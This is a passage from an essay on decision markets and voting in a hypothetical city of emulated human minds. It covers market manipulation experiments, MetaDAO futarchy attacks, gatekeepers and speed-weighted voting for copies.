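This protection doesn't raise the average payment to traders, but the sponsor needs enough money to cover a much larger worst case. The two-outcome market with *b* at 100 could lose at most 69.3. If the rejected option still has a 5% chance of being chosen, the largest possible loss is 20 times that, or about 1,386, and with a 1% chance it is about 6,931. Chen and colleagues suggest starting with a budget, working out the smallest chance the budget allows for each option, and giving the remaining probability to the best one. They also warn that an expert who trades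 several times might still mislead others at first and profit later. The manager must also be prepared to hire the slower developer sometimes, which they call "simply not credible behavior".

Later work has made such markets more practical. Chen and colleagues' experts report whole sets of probabilities. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) replaces these reports with trades in securities that give the same expected payoff. *Replication Markets* (2020) applies the idea to forecasts of whether scientific findings will hold up if the study is repeated. Each study might have a 5% chance of being repeated, with payoffs multiplied by 20, so traders have reason to examine all of them. Choosing studies at random does little harm, because picking a dull one wastes only one replication.

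*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes a way to avoid random choices. Experts forecast something that people can observe whatever the decision is, and the decision-maker uses it as a proxy for the consequences. A city could ask traders to forecast how well a test section of each trunk-line design will cool, measure all the sections, and then build the best design. Traders' pay would no longer depend on the choice, but a test section might reveal little about how the full line would affect profits.

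### What safes and spurs would change

An em city could let insiders trade on secrets much more freely than a human government can. A trader could send a spur into a safe that holds the finance office's confidential orders. The spur would read them, and only one bit would leave the safe, an instruction to buy or sell. The price would then reflect the orders even though nobody outside had seen them. The city would have to limit these visits, because a thousand spurs that each asked a different question could together reveal a thousand bits.

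The city might go further and hold the whole market inside a safe. Spurs of many traders would enter with the relevant files and trade until the prices settled, and only the decision would come out. No news could arrive between the final prices and the decision, and officials would have no information that the traders lacked. But the public couldn't see the prices, and the safe would need to keep a record of the trades until the exchange could measure the outcome. Paying the winners would also reveal something about what was in the files.

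Announcing the moment of decision would be harder. A one-minute gap between price and decision would feel like nearly 17 hours to an em running at a thousand times human speed, and almost two years to one running at a million times. A fast team could finish an engineering study in that minute. The city would have to let a program turn prices into decisions almost instantly, or offer "wait" as an option at very short intervals.

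Copies would also make experiments much easier. To test a rule about virtual offices, the city could make two copies of the same team, put each under a different version of the rule, and compare their work after a subjective month, which takes a kilo-em about 44 minutes. The teams would start out identical, so differences in skill or history couldn't explain the result. Traders could forecast the results of such trials as proxies for the citywide effect, though a rule that helps one team could still cause trouble when a million teams adopt it.

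Trunk lines are harder to copy. A random rejection has to stand until the exchange has measured the outcome, or there is nothing to compare the approved projects with. If that takes a year, the city's economy would double about 17 times. Rejecting 5% of projects that would each add 4 points loses an average of 0.2 points per project, and a rival city without the rule would keep those gains. A safe could protect the random draw from tampering, but it couldn't stop officials from building a valuable pipe that the draw had rejected. Large clans could handle the scaled payments, because an account that backs thousands of small bets can absorb a loss 20 times the usual size.

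## Manipulation, thin markets and the record of trials

The remedies for selection bias mostly assume that traders want only to win their bets. A clan that owns the city's biggest pipe-laying firm may care much more about whether the city builds another trunk line than about its bets. Suppose the line would be a mistake, and well-informed traders would price the profit index at 56 if the city builds it and 58 if it doesn't. The clan wants the "if built" price to be 61 when the city decides.

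### What it costs to move a price

The city's automated market maker will sell the clan as many contracts as it wants, at a rising price. If *p* is the fair price as a fraction of 1, and *r* is the price the clan pushes it to, the clan's expected loss if the city builds is

$$b\left[p\ln\frac{p}{r}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-r}\right]$$

With *b* at 100, moving the price from 0.56 to 0.61 takes about 20.6 contracts. They cost 12.1 and are worth 11.5 on average, so the clan loses about 0.5. If it moves the price twice as far, it loses about four times as much. If the city doesn't build, the exchange refunds the purchase, and the clan loses only the use of its money until then.

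Other traders can make manipulation much more expensive. Anyone who knows that the contracts are worth 0.56 can sell them at 0.61, and to hold the price up, the clan has to buy whatever they sell, losing 0.05 on each contract. If the building work is worth 1,000 to the clan, it profits from manipulation until others have sold it about 20,000 contracts. Averaging the price over a longer period gives other traders more time to sell.

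*An Introduction to Futarchy* (2014), by Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, summarizes Hanson's position as saying that sabotaging a futarchy takes a "51% attack", in which the manipulator needs more money than all the people willing to bet against them for profit.

### Why a manipulator might improve the forecast

Hanson also argues that a manipulator can make prices more accurate. *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea 2009) models a market in which some traders know something about the outcome, others trade for unrelated reasons, and one wants the price to be near a particular target. If everyone expects this last trader to push the price up by five points, they subtract five points, so the expected part of the push has no effect. The unexpected part distorts the price, but this gives informed traders more to gain from trading.

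Suppose an engineer can inspect the pipe's design at a cost of 300. In a quiet market, the inspection would earn only 200 in trading profit, so the engineer wouldn't do it. If a manipulator bets heavily on the wrong side and raises that profit to 500, the inspection is worth doing, and the engineer's trades move the price to reflect the result.

This works only if traders suspect that somebody is manipulating the price and some of them can find out the truth before the market closes. Perhaps only a dozen engineers could judge the pipe, and none of them is watching the market during a short window. They may also lack the money to outlast a clan that stands to gain a fortune from the building work.

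Even a confident expert can find it hard to bet on a small difference between two options. In Buterin's example, an analyst thinks a chief executive adds $0.08 to a share price of about $7.20, while prices in conditional markets imply $0.30. The analyst can sell "stays" shares and buy "leaves" shares. But the executive will probably stay, so the exchange will probably cancel the second trade. That leaves the analyst betting against the whole company, whose share price could easily end up $2.50 higher or lower for other reasons.

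The refund rule also weakens the defence. Traders who sell overpriced "if built" contracts profit only if the city builds the line. If their selling stops the project, they only get their money back. A commenter on *Votes as buy orders*, a proposal to combine voting with futarchy, notes that nobody has an incentive to commit money against a proposal that is almost certain to fail, so some such proposals must succeed. The commenter suggests a fee of 1% of the money requested, to deter people from submitting hopeless proposals on the chance that nobody notices.

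### Laboratory and field experiments

Hanson, Oprea and David Porter tested manipulation in a laboratory market in 2006. *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) describes the design. Participants traded an asset that would pay one of three amounts. The experimenters ruled out one wrong amount for half of the participants and the other wrong amount for the rest, so the group had enough information to work out the payout but no individual did. In some sessions, certain traders earned a bonus that rose with the median price, which gave them a reason to push it up. The other traders allowed for this, and the manipulation didn't work.

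The experiment borrowed its design from one that Plott and Sunder published in 1988. *When Do Security Markets Aggregate Dispersed Information?* (2020) reports that a better-powered attempt to replicate their key findings largely failed, although markets with a different mix of features did pool traders' information.

The manipulators in the 2006 experiment still lost money on bad trades. Deck and colleagues removed that restraint by paying manipulators only for misleading onlookers who were trying to guess what the traded asset was worth. In each three-minute round, eight traders, each with 300 units of cash, traded an asset worth either 100 or 0. Each trader had a private clue that was right two times in three. In 16 of the 20 rounds, they faced a manipulator who knew the asset's value and had 1,200 units, a third of all the cash.

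In two sessions without manipulators, average prices had correlations of 0.69 and 0.59 with the best estimate from all eight clues. In the session with manipulators, the correlation was 0.02. Unaccepted offers still contained useful information, but a market that trades only through an automated market maker has no such offers. The researchers ran only one session per condition. They also deliberately favoured the manipulator, so this is close to a worst case. It could still occur in decision markets, because a clan with enough to gain from a policy would care as little about trading losses as the manipulators in the experiment did.

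A much larger field experiment by Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, took place on Manifold, where users traded in a play currency that they could convert into charitable donations. From December 2023 to April 2024, the researchers randomly split 817 markets into three groups of roughly equal size. They placed bets that raised the price by five percentage points in one group and lowered it by five in another, and they left the third group alone. They then measured how long the difference between the raised and lowered prices lasted.

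| Time after the bets | Gap between raised and lowered prices | Share of the push undone |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 10 points | 0% |
| 7 days | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

Markets with more traders than the median undid 33% of the push within a week, compared with 17% for the others. Markets on questions that also appeared on Metaculus, a separate forecasting site, undid 47%, perhaps because traders could check the price against another estimate. In a follow-up with 110 markets that used a currency redeemable for dollars, the researchers moved prices up or down by four points at an average cost of $15.72. Prices may have corrected faster than in the first experiment, but the raised prices were still higher than the lowered ones on each of the next six days.

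These effects would be large enough to decide whether the trunk line is built. Suppose the clan raised the "if built" price from 56 to 61 and lowered the "if not built" price from 58 to 53. If traders undid a quarter of each change in a week, the "if built" price would still lead by about 5.5 points, more than the 4-point lead that won approval for the original trunk line.

However, the average market in the main experiment had only 27 traders, and no decision depended on it. Traders had little reason to suspect manipulation and could reasonably treat an unexplained bet as a sign that somebody knew something. Hanson and Oprea's argument applies to markets where traders watch for manipulation, but the experiment does show that thin markets don't correct themselves quickly when traders aren't watching for it.

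Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021) found in the laboratory that managers made too little use of market prices when manipulators might be present, and chose worse policies even when nobody was manipulating the market. If market prices are only advisory, an official might therefore ignore a good forecast because a clan could have tampered with it.

### Organisations that let markets decide

Most of the evidence from real decisions comes from decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs, which keep their funds in programs on a blockchain and are governed by the holders of a token. MetaDAO, launched in November 2023, runs decision markets for itself and for other DAOs, with the price of the DAO's token as the outcome measure. Each proposal has a PASS market and a FAIL market in the token, and only trades in the winning market count. The proposal passes if the average PASS price is higher than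 the average FAIL price by a set margin, which was 3% in the version that Blockworks' *Understanding futarchy on Solana* describes.

Galaxy's *The State of Onchain Futarchy* counted 62 decisions in nine DAOs by early 2025. Since May 2024, when a second version of the system started, traders had made 10,318 swaps worth $2.26 million, or roughly $54,000 per decision. Pine Analytics' *MetaDAO Q4 2025 Quarterly Report* puts trading on proposals at $205,000 in the third quarter of 2025 and $3.6 million in the fourth, when six new projects raised money through the platform. MetaDAO's revenue fell by almost 80% in the following quarter, according to Blockworks Research's *Futarchy everywhere*.

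MetaDAO has changed its design twice to deal with thin trading. The first version used an order book, where a trade happens only when a buyer and a seller agree on a price. The security firm Neodyme explains that this led to liquidity problems, so the second version used an automated market maker. In late 2025 MetaDAO introduced another market maker that puts part of a token's ordinary trading pool into its decision markets.

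Traders have blocked several attempts to take money from these organisations. In an early case, Ben Hawkins proposed to buy $50,000 of MetaDAO's tokens below the market price. MetaDAO's founder says in Solana Compass' *The Rise of MetaDAO* that Hawkins spent $250,000 trying and failing to get the proposal passed. The Defiant's *MetaDAO Community Votes Against VC Discount in $6M OTC Deal* reports that traders later rejected a discounted sale to venture investors, one of whom later admitted that the discount was too big.

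In the most serious attack, on 31 July 2026, somebody proposed that Umbra, a privacy project, send $1.57 million, nearly its entire treasury, to the proposer's wallet. Blockworks Research's *The Market Said No* describes how the attacker bought PASS tokens in small amounts, then sold $103,600 of FAIL tokens and drove their price down to $0.26. Other traders bought the cheap FAIL tokens and sold the expensive PASS ones, at one point making 67 trades in eight minutes. The attacker committed about $135,000, but the proposal failed with PASS 17% below FAIL. A month earlier, an attacker bought about $4.4 million of the tokens that govern BonkDAO, which decides by ordinary voting, approved their own proposal with few others taking part, and took an estimated $20 million.

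Umbra's traders did well, but the attacker made it easier for them. Because the proposal failed, only trades in the FAIL market counted, and the attacker had sold tokens there far too cheaply. If the attacker had bought PASS tokens without selling in the FAIL market, the people who stopped the theft would have earned nothing. The attacker also gave up after committing less than a tenth of what success would have been worth. Total trading came to only $358,000, so a richer attacker might have won. Almost everybody could also see that giving away the treasury was bad for the token, whereas few people could tell whether a trunk line was worth building.

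A market can also approve a decision that nobody carries out. In June 2026 a MetaDAO market approved an offer to buy out holders of ZKFG, a token connected with ZINC, a gaming and decentralised-finance protocol with high revenue. The buyout didn't go ahead because the proposal had no escrow documents, unclear terms for intellectual property, and invalid instructions to the blockchain. A second proposal included a 90-day block on new governance proposals affecting ZINC if the money didn't arrive. ZINC's team objected. The buyout still needed the team's support, and the two sides began negotiating privately, as Solana Compass' *ZINC blocks MetaDAO buyout proposal as governance dispute heads to private talks* reports. A third proposal then passed, with an expected payout of $450,000 to $585,000, according to Solana Compass' *MetaDAO's futarchy just executed its first onchain take private as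 ZKFG-008 passes*.

### The case for a gatekeeper

*Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, a 2026 post on the Ethereum research forum, describes five ways to pass a bad proposal in an organisation that maximises its token price. One exploits selection bias by timing the proposal around news. The post's examples of the other four assume that a token is worth $1.00 if the proposal fails, and that the proposal passes only if the PASS price is at least 2% above the FAIL price.

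In the simplest scheme, a proposer asks for $1 million for useless consulting. If a token would be worth $0.98 after the proposal passed, holding the PASS price at $1.02 costs the proposer $0.04 for every token that others sell. The scheme is profitable if they sell fewer than 25 million tokens, which they may, because a holder who sells PASS tokens gives up that stake in the organisation if the proposal passes, and many would rather accept a 2% loss. If they sell only 10 million, the proposer spends $400,000 to gain $1 million. Letting outsiders bet against the proposal would help, but they would have to accept the risk of being wrong.

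In the second scheme, the proposer does useful work only if opposition is strong. The payment is $300,000, the work costs $180,000, and a token is worth $0.99 if the work isn't done. If traders sell 4 million tokens, holding up the price costs $120,000, so the proposer does that and skips the work. If they sell 10 million, holding up the price without doing the work would cost $300,000, so the proposer does the work, which makes the tokens worth what the proposer paid for them.

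A proposer can also scare off opponents by keeping the details secret. In the post's example, a sceptic thinks a confidential deal has a 60% chance of being bad and a 40% chance of being excellent. Betting against it would earn $26,000 if it is bad and lose $60,000 if it is excellent, for an expected loss of $8,400. The sceptic therefore stays out, despite thinking the deal is probably bad.

The last scheme is blackmail. A firm that supplies an organisation with liquidity asks for a $500,000 grant that is worth $100,000 to the organisation, and threatens to leave if it is refused. The threat lowers the FAIL price to $0.965. The PASS price is only $0.99, but that is now more than 2% higher, so the proposal passes even though the prices are correct and nobody has manipulated them. The organisation would do better with a reputation for never giving in, but it can't build one if it decides each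 proposal by comparing two prices.

The post concludes that people have to review proposals and reject the vague ones, the threats and the contracts that nobody can enforce. This makes the organisation much less decentralised, because reviewers can let their own harmful proposals through and block any proposal to stop them.

One reader replied that traders already punish this kind of extraction. If a payment took 1% or 2% of an organisation's value, the reader would pay 5% to 10% less for the token, because the payment would show that insiders could exploit the organisation. The post's author answered that this defence relies on selection bias, which other proposers can exploit, and that many holders would keep their tokens even at that discount. The author's answer seems right, and the Umbra case doesn't refute it. The schemes work best when the harm is small or hard to see, and successes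 of that kind are less likely to make the news.

MetaDAO already has something like a gatekeeper. According to a disclosure document published by Blockworks, any three members of a group of keyholders can remove or cancel proposals and upgrade the software. The group includes members of the company that MetaDAO pays to develop the platform. MetaDAO plans to give up these powers eventually. The document also lists Hanson as an adviser, paid in tokens equal to 0.1% of the supply.

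### Sabotage and retaliation

Traders can also manipulate the outcome instead of the price. Someone who has sold 100,000 "if built" contracts at 0.62 gains 5,000 by damaging enough pumps to lower the index by five points. Techdirt's *Prediction Markets Promised Better Information* (2026) warns that high stakes on a single measure give people reason to corrupt it. *Prediction markets can work without money on the line* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026) lists manipulated temperature readings and threats to journalists among the recent scandals around betting platforms.

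A whole city's profits are harder to sabotage than one thermometer. But if a cooling authority used a narrower measure, such as the cost of cooling one district, a single maintenance crew could decide who wins the bets. The city could limit how much anyone may bet on a bad outcome, though this would also restrict honest traders who wanted to bet against a manipulator.

A trader who controls the outcome can also drive other traders away. Platypus Economics (2026) describes a White House teleprompter operator who made about $100,000 by betting on what the president would say. *I Championed Prediction Markets. Look What They've Become* argues that markets can stop working once people suspect that the person on the other side of every trade has that kind of advantage.

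Honest insiders may be punished for trading. In *Futarchy Futurism*, Hanson writes that small, secretive organisations are poor candidates for decision markets, because so few people know enough to trade that their trades reveal who they are. An em city could have this problem despite its huge population. If the only ems who have inspected a pipe are 20 copies of one engineer, a sudden fall in the "if built" price points to their clan. An employer could then refuse to hire any of the clan's billion members, so the clan might forbid its engineers to trade.

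### A thousand clans

Hanson estimates that there would be about 1,000 leading clans. If they were equally rich, each would have 0.1% of their combined wealth, far less than the third of the cash that Deck and colleagues gave their manipulator. Other clans could also use cheap spurs for research and spread their risk over thousands of markets, which would help them correct a manipulated price. But only the clans that understand a question can correct its price with confidence. If five clans do nearly all the city's cooling work and one of them wants the contract, it could easily have a fifth of the informed money.

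The five clans might supply only a few independent opinions, however many copies trade. If *n* forecasters are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of *ρ* with one another, their average is as accurate as that of

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent forecasters. As *n* grows, this approaches 1/*ρ*. If the errors of copies in the same clan have a correlation of 0.5, a billion of them are worth two independent forecasters. A thousand such clans would be worth 2,000 if they had nothing in common. But a correlation of only 0.01 between copies in different clans would reduce this to about 95, and clans that succeeded in the same economy, and perhaps trained on the same material, could easily be that similar. These correlations are only illustrations, since nobody has measured how alike copies' mistakes would be. A market price isn't a simple average either, but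 it can't remove an error that everybody shares.

Copies would still learn different facts. A clan member who maintains pumps and another who sells office space start with the same habits of judgment, but each can trade on what they learn at work. Copies who all read the same report add much less information. In Deck and colleagues' experiment, an outcome favoured by six of the eight clues has a 94% chance. If all eight traders were copies who saw the same single clue, the outcome it favoured would have only a 67% chance. An observer who mistook them for eight traders with independent clues would put it at 99.6%.

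Shared judgment can make a market either harder or easier to manipulate. In Rasooly and Rozzi's simulations, a price was harder to move when traders agreed beforehand about what it should be. A rich clan with a firm view would therefore resist a manipulator, but it would equally resist an outsider who had found a real flaw in the pipe. In the same simulations, a false price never recovered if traders adopted the market price as their own belief. Some humans will usually distrust a sudden price move, but if one copy finds it convincing, a billion others might too. A manipulator could study a single member of the clan to learn what would persuade the rest.

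Differences in speed could give a rich manipulator another advantage. The 20-minute price test suggested earlier would feel like two weeks to a kilo-em, but like 38 years to an em that runs a million times faster than a human. A clan that could afford a few such fast traders could study and respond to every move its slower opponents made.

Blackmail would also be easier in some ways. A clan that ran the only cooling main could threaten to shut it off if its proposal failed, which would make the city's prospects without the proposal look much worse. Unlike an anonymous blockchain user, who can disappear after making a threat, the clan would have to live with its reputation, but the city might have nobody else to run the pipes.

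The city could reduce some of these problems by publishing how many independent clans, as well as how many traders, had bet on each side, and by paying more for forecasts from minds unlike those already in the market. However, it would then have to know which clan was behind each account, and an employer could use that information to retaliate. A safe might keep this information private by checking the accounts and releasing only one bit, such as whether any clan held more than a tenth of the contracts. Somebody would still have to build the safe, certify it and decide what to do if the answer was yes, and a clan with that job would in effect be the gatekeeper.

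## Votes for copies and coalitions of clans

Somebody has to appoint the gatekeepers and elect the legislature that defines futarchy's outcome measure. In a human city, voters do both, directly or through representatives. But an em voter could make a thousand copies on the morning of the election, all with the same opinions. An em city has to decide how much a copy's vote counts and how to deal with the large clans that would cast most of the votes under almost any rule.

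### How a clan would govern itself

Hanson expects clans to be units of finance, liability and politics because their members would trust one another so much. Outsiders would also have reasons to deal with the whole clan. A spur that will end within hours has no savings to lose, so the threat of a fine won't stop it from stealing a coolant design. If courts fine its clan instead, the clan has a reason to watch its spurs, and it probably knows better than the police what tempts them. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, make a similar point about groups whose members would sacrifice themselves for a common goal. The threat of personal punishment doesn't deter such members, so courts may have to target the group's goals or whoever created the members.

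Lenders would also find clans convenient. If 10,000 copies of one person have borrowed to train as engineers and 9,700 have repaid, a bank has good evidence about whether the next copy who applies will repay. The bank would still want the clan's guarantee, because a copy can end before the loan is due.

Clans would have to work at staying united. Hanson expects them to stop members from arguing or competing with one another, partly by keeping them from meeting directly and by having only one member in any social setting. A clan could also coach its members through voices in their heads, using statistics on how similar copies had fared.

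A clan's leaders and members would all be copies of the same person. Hanson thinks the em world would select for personalities that are good at governing their own copies. If a person bullies subordinates and also resents being bullied, a clan of that person's copies will waste time on quarrels and may lose work to a clan whose members get along. This selection might be weak, since a clan of brilliant programmers could quarrel often and still win work. Skill at governing copies also might not transfer to a city, because a leader who has only had to persuade copies has had little practice with people who start from other assumptions.

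Even copies can have conflicting interests. Suppose a clan could earn more by ending the 1% of its members who service an obsolete cooling system. The other 99% would gain, the leader may never have done that work, and the clan's habit of avoiding arguments leaves the 1% with few ways to object. The 1% might get more support from teammates in other clans. Hanson expects most ems to take their clan for granted and put their energy into their job, team and associates. He also lists the break-up of clans as a variation on his main scenario.

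*The Costs and Benefits of Clan Culture*, a study of Chinese counties in the early years of the People's Republic, finds that kinship ties can help clan members cooperate but can also help an elite control them. Whether members benefit depends heavily on the institutions around them. A united em clan might likewise look after its pump engineers or leave them unheard.

### One em, one vote

An em's running cost is proportional to its speed, so the budget for one kilo-em could instead run a thousand ems at human speed, or a billion at a millionth of human speed. If every em has one vote, a clan that runs the slowest copies gets a billion votes for the cost of one kilo-em's vote. Those copies would take more than 11 days to do what a human-speed em thinks in a second, but the clan could copy them from an em who had already decided how to vote. The cost of storing so many minds would limit their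 number, but probably not enough to keep the election meaningful.

If one clan made copies to gain votes, rival clans would have to do the same. If two equal clans each doubled their membership before an election, the result would not change, but both would have paid to run idle voters. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) expect that if humans could duplicate themselves, they would change their constitutions so that elections could not be won by whoever could afford the most "voting-clones". In their later paper, Bostrom and Shulman conclude that society must either modify one person, one vote or regulate the mass production of minds that reliably support a cause.

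### Weighting votes by speed

Hanson's alternative, speed-weighted voting, makes an em's vote proportional to how fast its mind runs. If a clan runs *n* copies at speed *s*, and hardware costs *k* per unit of speed, then

$$\text{votes}=ns,\qquad \text{cost}=kns,\qquad \frac{\text{votes}}{\text{cost}}=\frac{1}{k}$$

The number of copies cancels out, so a clan can't gain votes by splitting the same budget among more of them.

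| How a clan spends one budget | Speed of each copy (human = 1) | Votes at one per em | Votes weighted by speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 copy | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 copies | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 billion copies | 0.000001 | 1 billion | 1,000 |

This depends on cost being strictly proportional to speed. If cost rose with speed to the power 1.1, a kilo-em would get only half as many votes per dollar as an em at human speed, and clans would again benefit from making slow copies. Shulman and Bostrom note that costs would rise faster than speed near the limits of the technology. A city could fix this by basing votes directly on hardware cost, which would also make it obvious what the rule rewards.

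*Ideas wanted*, a 2013 LessWrong discussion about democracy in an em world, raised the same problem. One contributor asked whether an em running at ten times human speed should have ten times the voting power, since a four-year term would feel like 40 years to it. Another replied that if ems can buy speed, this approximately means "more power to rich people". The first contributor expected there to be cheaper ways to turn money into political influence.

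The reply about rich people is right, but the rule would not simply put investors in charge. Most ems would earn little more than the cost of their hardware and utilities, so a clan that earned 5% of the city's wages would have roughly 5% of the votes. An investor who owned half the city but ran few ems would have few votes until they spent their fortune on running more. Among workers, the rule would favour faster ems. Hanson expects em speeds to fall into classes, each about eight times as fast as the one below and higher in status, so a manager one class up would have as many votes as eight workers.

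Slow residents would have hardly any say. One kilo-em would have as many votes as a thousand ordinary humans, or as a million retirees running at a thousandth of human speed. A profit measure leaves out largely the same residents, so they could expect little help from either the markets or the legislature.

Weighted voting is already common. Plurality, an online book about technology and democracy, gives the example of companies in which each share carries one vote. A shareholder who votes for a bad policy owns part of the company it harms, while a clan that does so may only be renting hardware in the city and could run its copies elsewhere after the election.

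One LessWrong contributor pointed out that an election can show which side would win a fight, so that the weaker side doesn't start one. This is an argument for giving votes to whoever commands the most hardware. In a city where hardware means workers and probably soldiers, speed-weighted votes might show the likely winner better than a head count. But the same contributor worried that once votes had finely graded weights, competing for weight could become as draining as open conflict.

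### Buying weight and checking it

Suppose a coalition has a share *v* of the votes and adds idle ems equal to a fraction *x* of all the em hardware already running in the city. It reaches half the votes when

$$\frac{v+x}{1+x}=\frac{1}{2},\qquad\text{so}\qquad x=1-2v$$

A coalition with 45% of the votes needs extra hardware equal to a tenth of the city's total to reach half the votes. Running that hardware for a year would be very expensive, but an hour would cost less than 1/8,000 as much. Ems can also speed up temporarily, so the city shouldn't weight votes by speed on election day. It could instead weight them by the total subjective time each clan's members have lived in the city since the last election, so that a clan would have to pay for its extra votes throughout the term.

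Verifying all this requires intrusive monitoring. A clan could register 1,000 kilo-ems and run only one, which answers whenever an official calls. To catch this, inspectors would have to call all 1,000 at the same moment and time their replies, or look inside the computers. They would also have to check that the clan wasn't claiming the same ems in another city. The city could meter each building's power and cooling instead, but that would give votes to machines that don't run ems and give fewer votes to clans with more efficient hardware.

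Bostrom and Shulman think that a society of digital minds must in any case be able to monitor privately owned computers, to prevent hidden abuse. They suggest inspectors who have full access, report only whether they found a crime, and then discard their memories. If an inspector's source code is public, everyone can check how it works. An em city could similarly use spurs in safes to release each clan's total speed without revealing what its members were working on. However, the election would then depend on whoever certified the inspectors. A firm that controls its workers' hardware could also slow down those who planned to vote for higher taxes on firms.

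### Splitting, delaying and merging votes

The LessWrong discussion produced several ways to avoid measuring speed. The simplest is to divide an em's vote among its copies. If somebody with one vote makes 99 copies, each of the 100 has a hundredth of a vote, and the result of an election changes only if someone changes their mind. Shulman and Bostrom mention a similar rule.

This would deal with copying, but each clan would share one vote among its members, so a clan of ten would have as much power as a clan of a billion. Large clans would have little reason to accept that. They could respond by paying more humans to be scanned, since each new original would bring a new vote. Spurs would also complicate the accounting. When the plumber's thousand spurs end, their fractions of a vote have to return to the survivor, or the clan loses political power.

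Another contributor suggested that new copies wait to vote until they have diverged from the original, much as children wait 18 years. A waiting period would stop clans from making copies on election day and ending them right after, but it wouldn't stop a clan that planned ahead, since 18 subjective years take less than a week for a kilo-em. Many copies would also still agree with one another after 18 years. The contributors considered testing whether a copy had diverged or had adopted the population's values, but pointed out that a mind could learn to pass such a test while keeping its old aims. One added that if a government decided how copies must differ in order to make them vote differently, it might as well set the policy itself.

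Licensing copies might be harder still. A critic in the discussion predicted either a huge class of unlicensed copies without votes or a huge underworld that the government would have to suppress brutally. Another contributor proposed deterring illegal copying by transferring the offender's property and legal rights to the copy, but this would not deter an em that cares as much about its copy as about itself.

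The most original proposal replaces voting with a composite representative made from memories contributed by each citizen. The representative would remember, for example, both losing a child and living in poverty. Because duplicate memories count only once, a person would gain no influence by making copies. Nobody could build such a representative in Hanson's main scenario, since ems don't understand minds well enough to merge them. Even if they did, somebody would have to decide which memories were duplicates, and a billion copies who had lived separately for a year would all have new memories to add.

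### Markets in votes and juries drawn by lot

Hanson lists vote sales, citizenship sales and random juries of voters among the practices that em competition might bring. Vote sales would let people who care strongly about an issue buy influence from people who don't, but they would also let a clan buy a harmful policy cheaply. Suppose a policy would give one clan 40 and cost 1,000 voters 0.1 each, for a total loss of 100. Each voter might sell their vote for 0.01, knowing that it will almost certainly not decide the result. The clan could then buy a majority of 501 votes for about 5.

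If ten clans control those 1,000 votes in equal blocs, each stands to lose 10 and knows that its bloc could decide the vote. Six blocs at nearly 10 each would cost more than the policy is worth to the buyer. But each clan also has to worry that six others will sell first, leaving it with the loss and no payment, and this worry could bring the price down again. The ten would have to form a coalition and hold out together.

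A city could sell citizenship by issuing a fixed number of tradable memberships, each with one vote. A new copy would have no vote until somebody bought it a membership, so the city would only need a register of owners and wouldn't have to monitor minds. This would work much like shareholder voting and have the same weakness. A clan that bought 51% of the memberships could vote to tax the other members for its own benefit, unless courts outside its control protected them.

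Choosing jurors by lot makes it harder for lobbyists to know whom to pay. The city would have to weight the draw by speed or some other fixed measure, because giving every copy an equal chance would again reward slow copies. A random draw would also let the minority win sometimes. If a coalition has 60% of the weight and its members always vote together, its opponents would have a majority on a jury of 12 about 16% of the time, and on a jury of 101 about 2% of the time.

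Spurs would make unusually good jurors. They could hear confidential evidence in a safe, release a one-bit verdict, and end before anybody could reward or punish them. A lobbyist could still offer money to their clans, but couldn't tell which clans had earned it because nobody outside would know how each juror had voted. It is harder to stop lobbyists from studying jurors in advance. Bostrom and Shulman warn that people could experiment on one copy to find psychological weaknesses and then use them against the whole clan. If jurors were drawn from 1,000 well-known clans, lobbyists could already have studied most of those clans this way.

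### Why coalitions would shift

Suppose three clans, A, B and C, each have a third of the votes, and the city has 90 units of revenue to divide between them. They start with (0, 50, 40), which gives nothing to A. A offers C an even split, and (45, 0, 45) wins because A and C both gain. B then offers A a better deal, and (50, 40, 0) wins with their votes. C, which now has nothing, proposes (0, 50, 40) to B. Both gain, so the proposal wins and the city returns to its original division.

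No other division would be safe, because two clans can always outvote a third that has a share and split that share between them. This is a majority cycle, in which a majority prefers each option to the one before, and the first option to the last. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in the 18th century. Kenneth Arrow later proved that no way of combining voters' rankings into one consistent ranking can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions.

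A cycle gives a lot of power to whoever decides what comes to a vote. If A controls the agenda, it can start from an equal division and propose

$$(30,30,30)\to(45,45,0)\to(60,0,30)\to(88,2,0)$$

Each proposal gives A and one other clan more than they had, so each passes by two votes to one. B and C end up with 2 between them. They could avoid this by looking ahead and refusing the first offer, but each has to trust the other to refuse as well.

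Human majorities are more stable than coalitions of clans would be, partly because millions of voters have party loyalties and are hard to bring into a new deal. Clans would be far easier to negotiate with, because a few delegates could promise a billion votes and probably deliver them. Spurs could also compare possible alliances cheaply. Even 11 equal clans could form 1,024 different majorities. Hanson thinks shifting coalitions of clans may dominate the politics of em cities and firms.

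A clan's share of the votes would be a poor guide to its power. If three clans have 49%, 49% and 2% of the votes, any two have a majority, so the smallest has as much bargaining power as the others. Under speed-weighted voting, if one of the large clans then adds 3% to the city's em hardware, it gains a majority and the other two lose all their power. Clans near such a threshold would have strong reasons to buy hardware that nobody needed for work.

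### What might hold a coalition together

Clans that have to live together might care more about their reputation than about a single division of revenue. A clan that abandoned its partners for another 5 units might find no partners next time. Ems who personally remember a betrayal can copy themselves with that memory, so they might hold it against the clan for a long time.

Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002) give another reason for loyalty in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*. They distinguish everyone who has a say in choosing a leader from the smallest group whose support keeps the leader in power. Suppose a ruler needs the support of any 20 of 1,000 similar clans. A clan that helped to replace the ruler would have only about a 2% chance of a place among the next ruler's 20, so it would probably stay loyal. If the ruler needed 501 clans, the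 chance would be about even, so changing sides would be much less risky. A ruler who needs only 20 clans can reward them with private favours, such as space in the centre, while one who needs 501 has to rely more on policies that benefit the whole city. Most clans would therefore probably prefer the large coalition, although the small one would be more stable.

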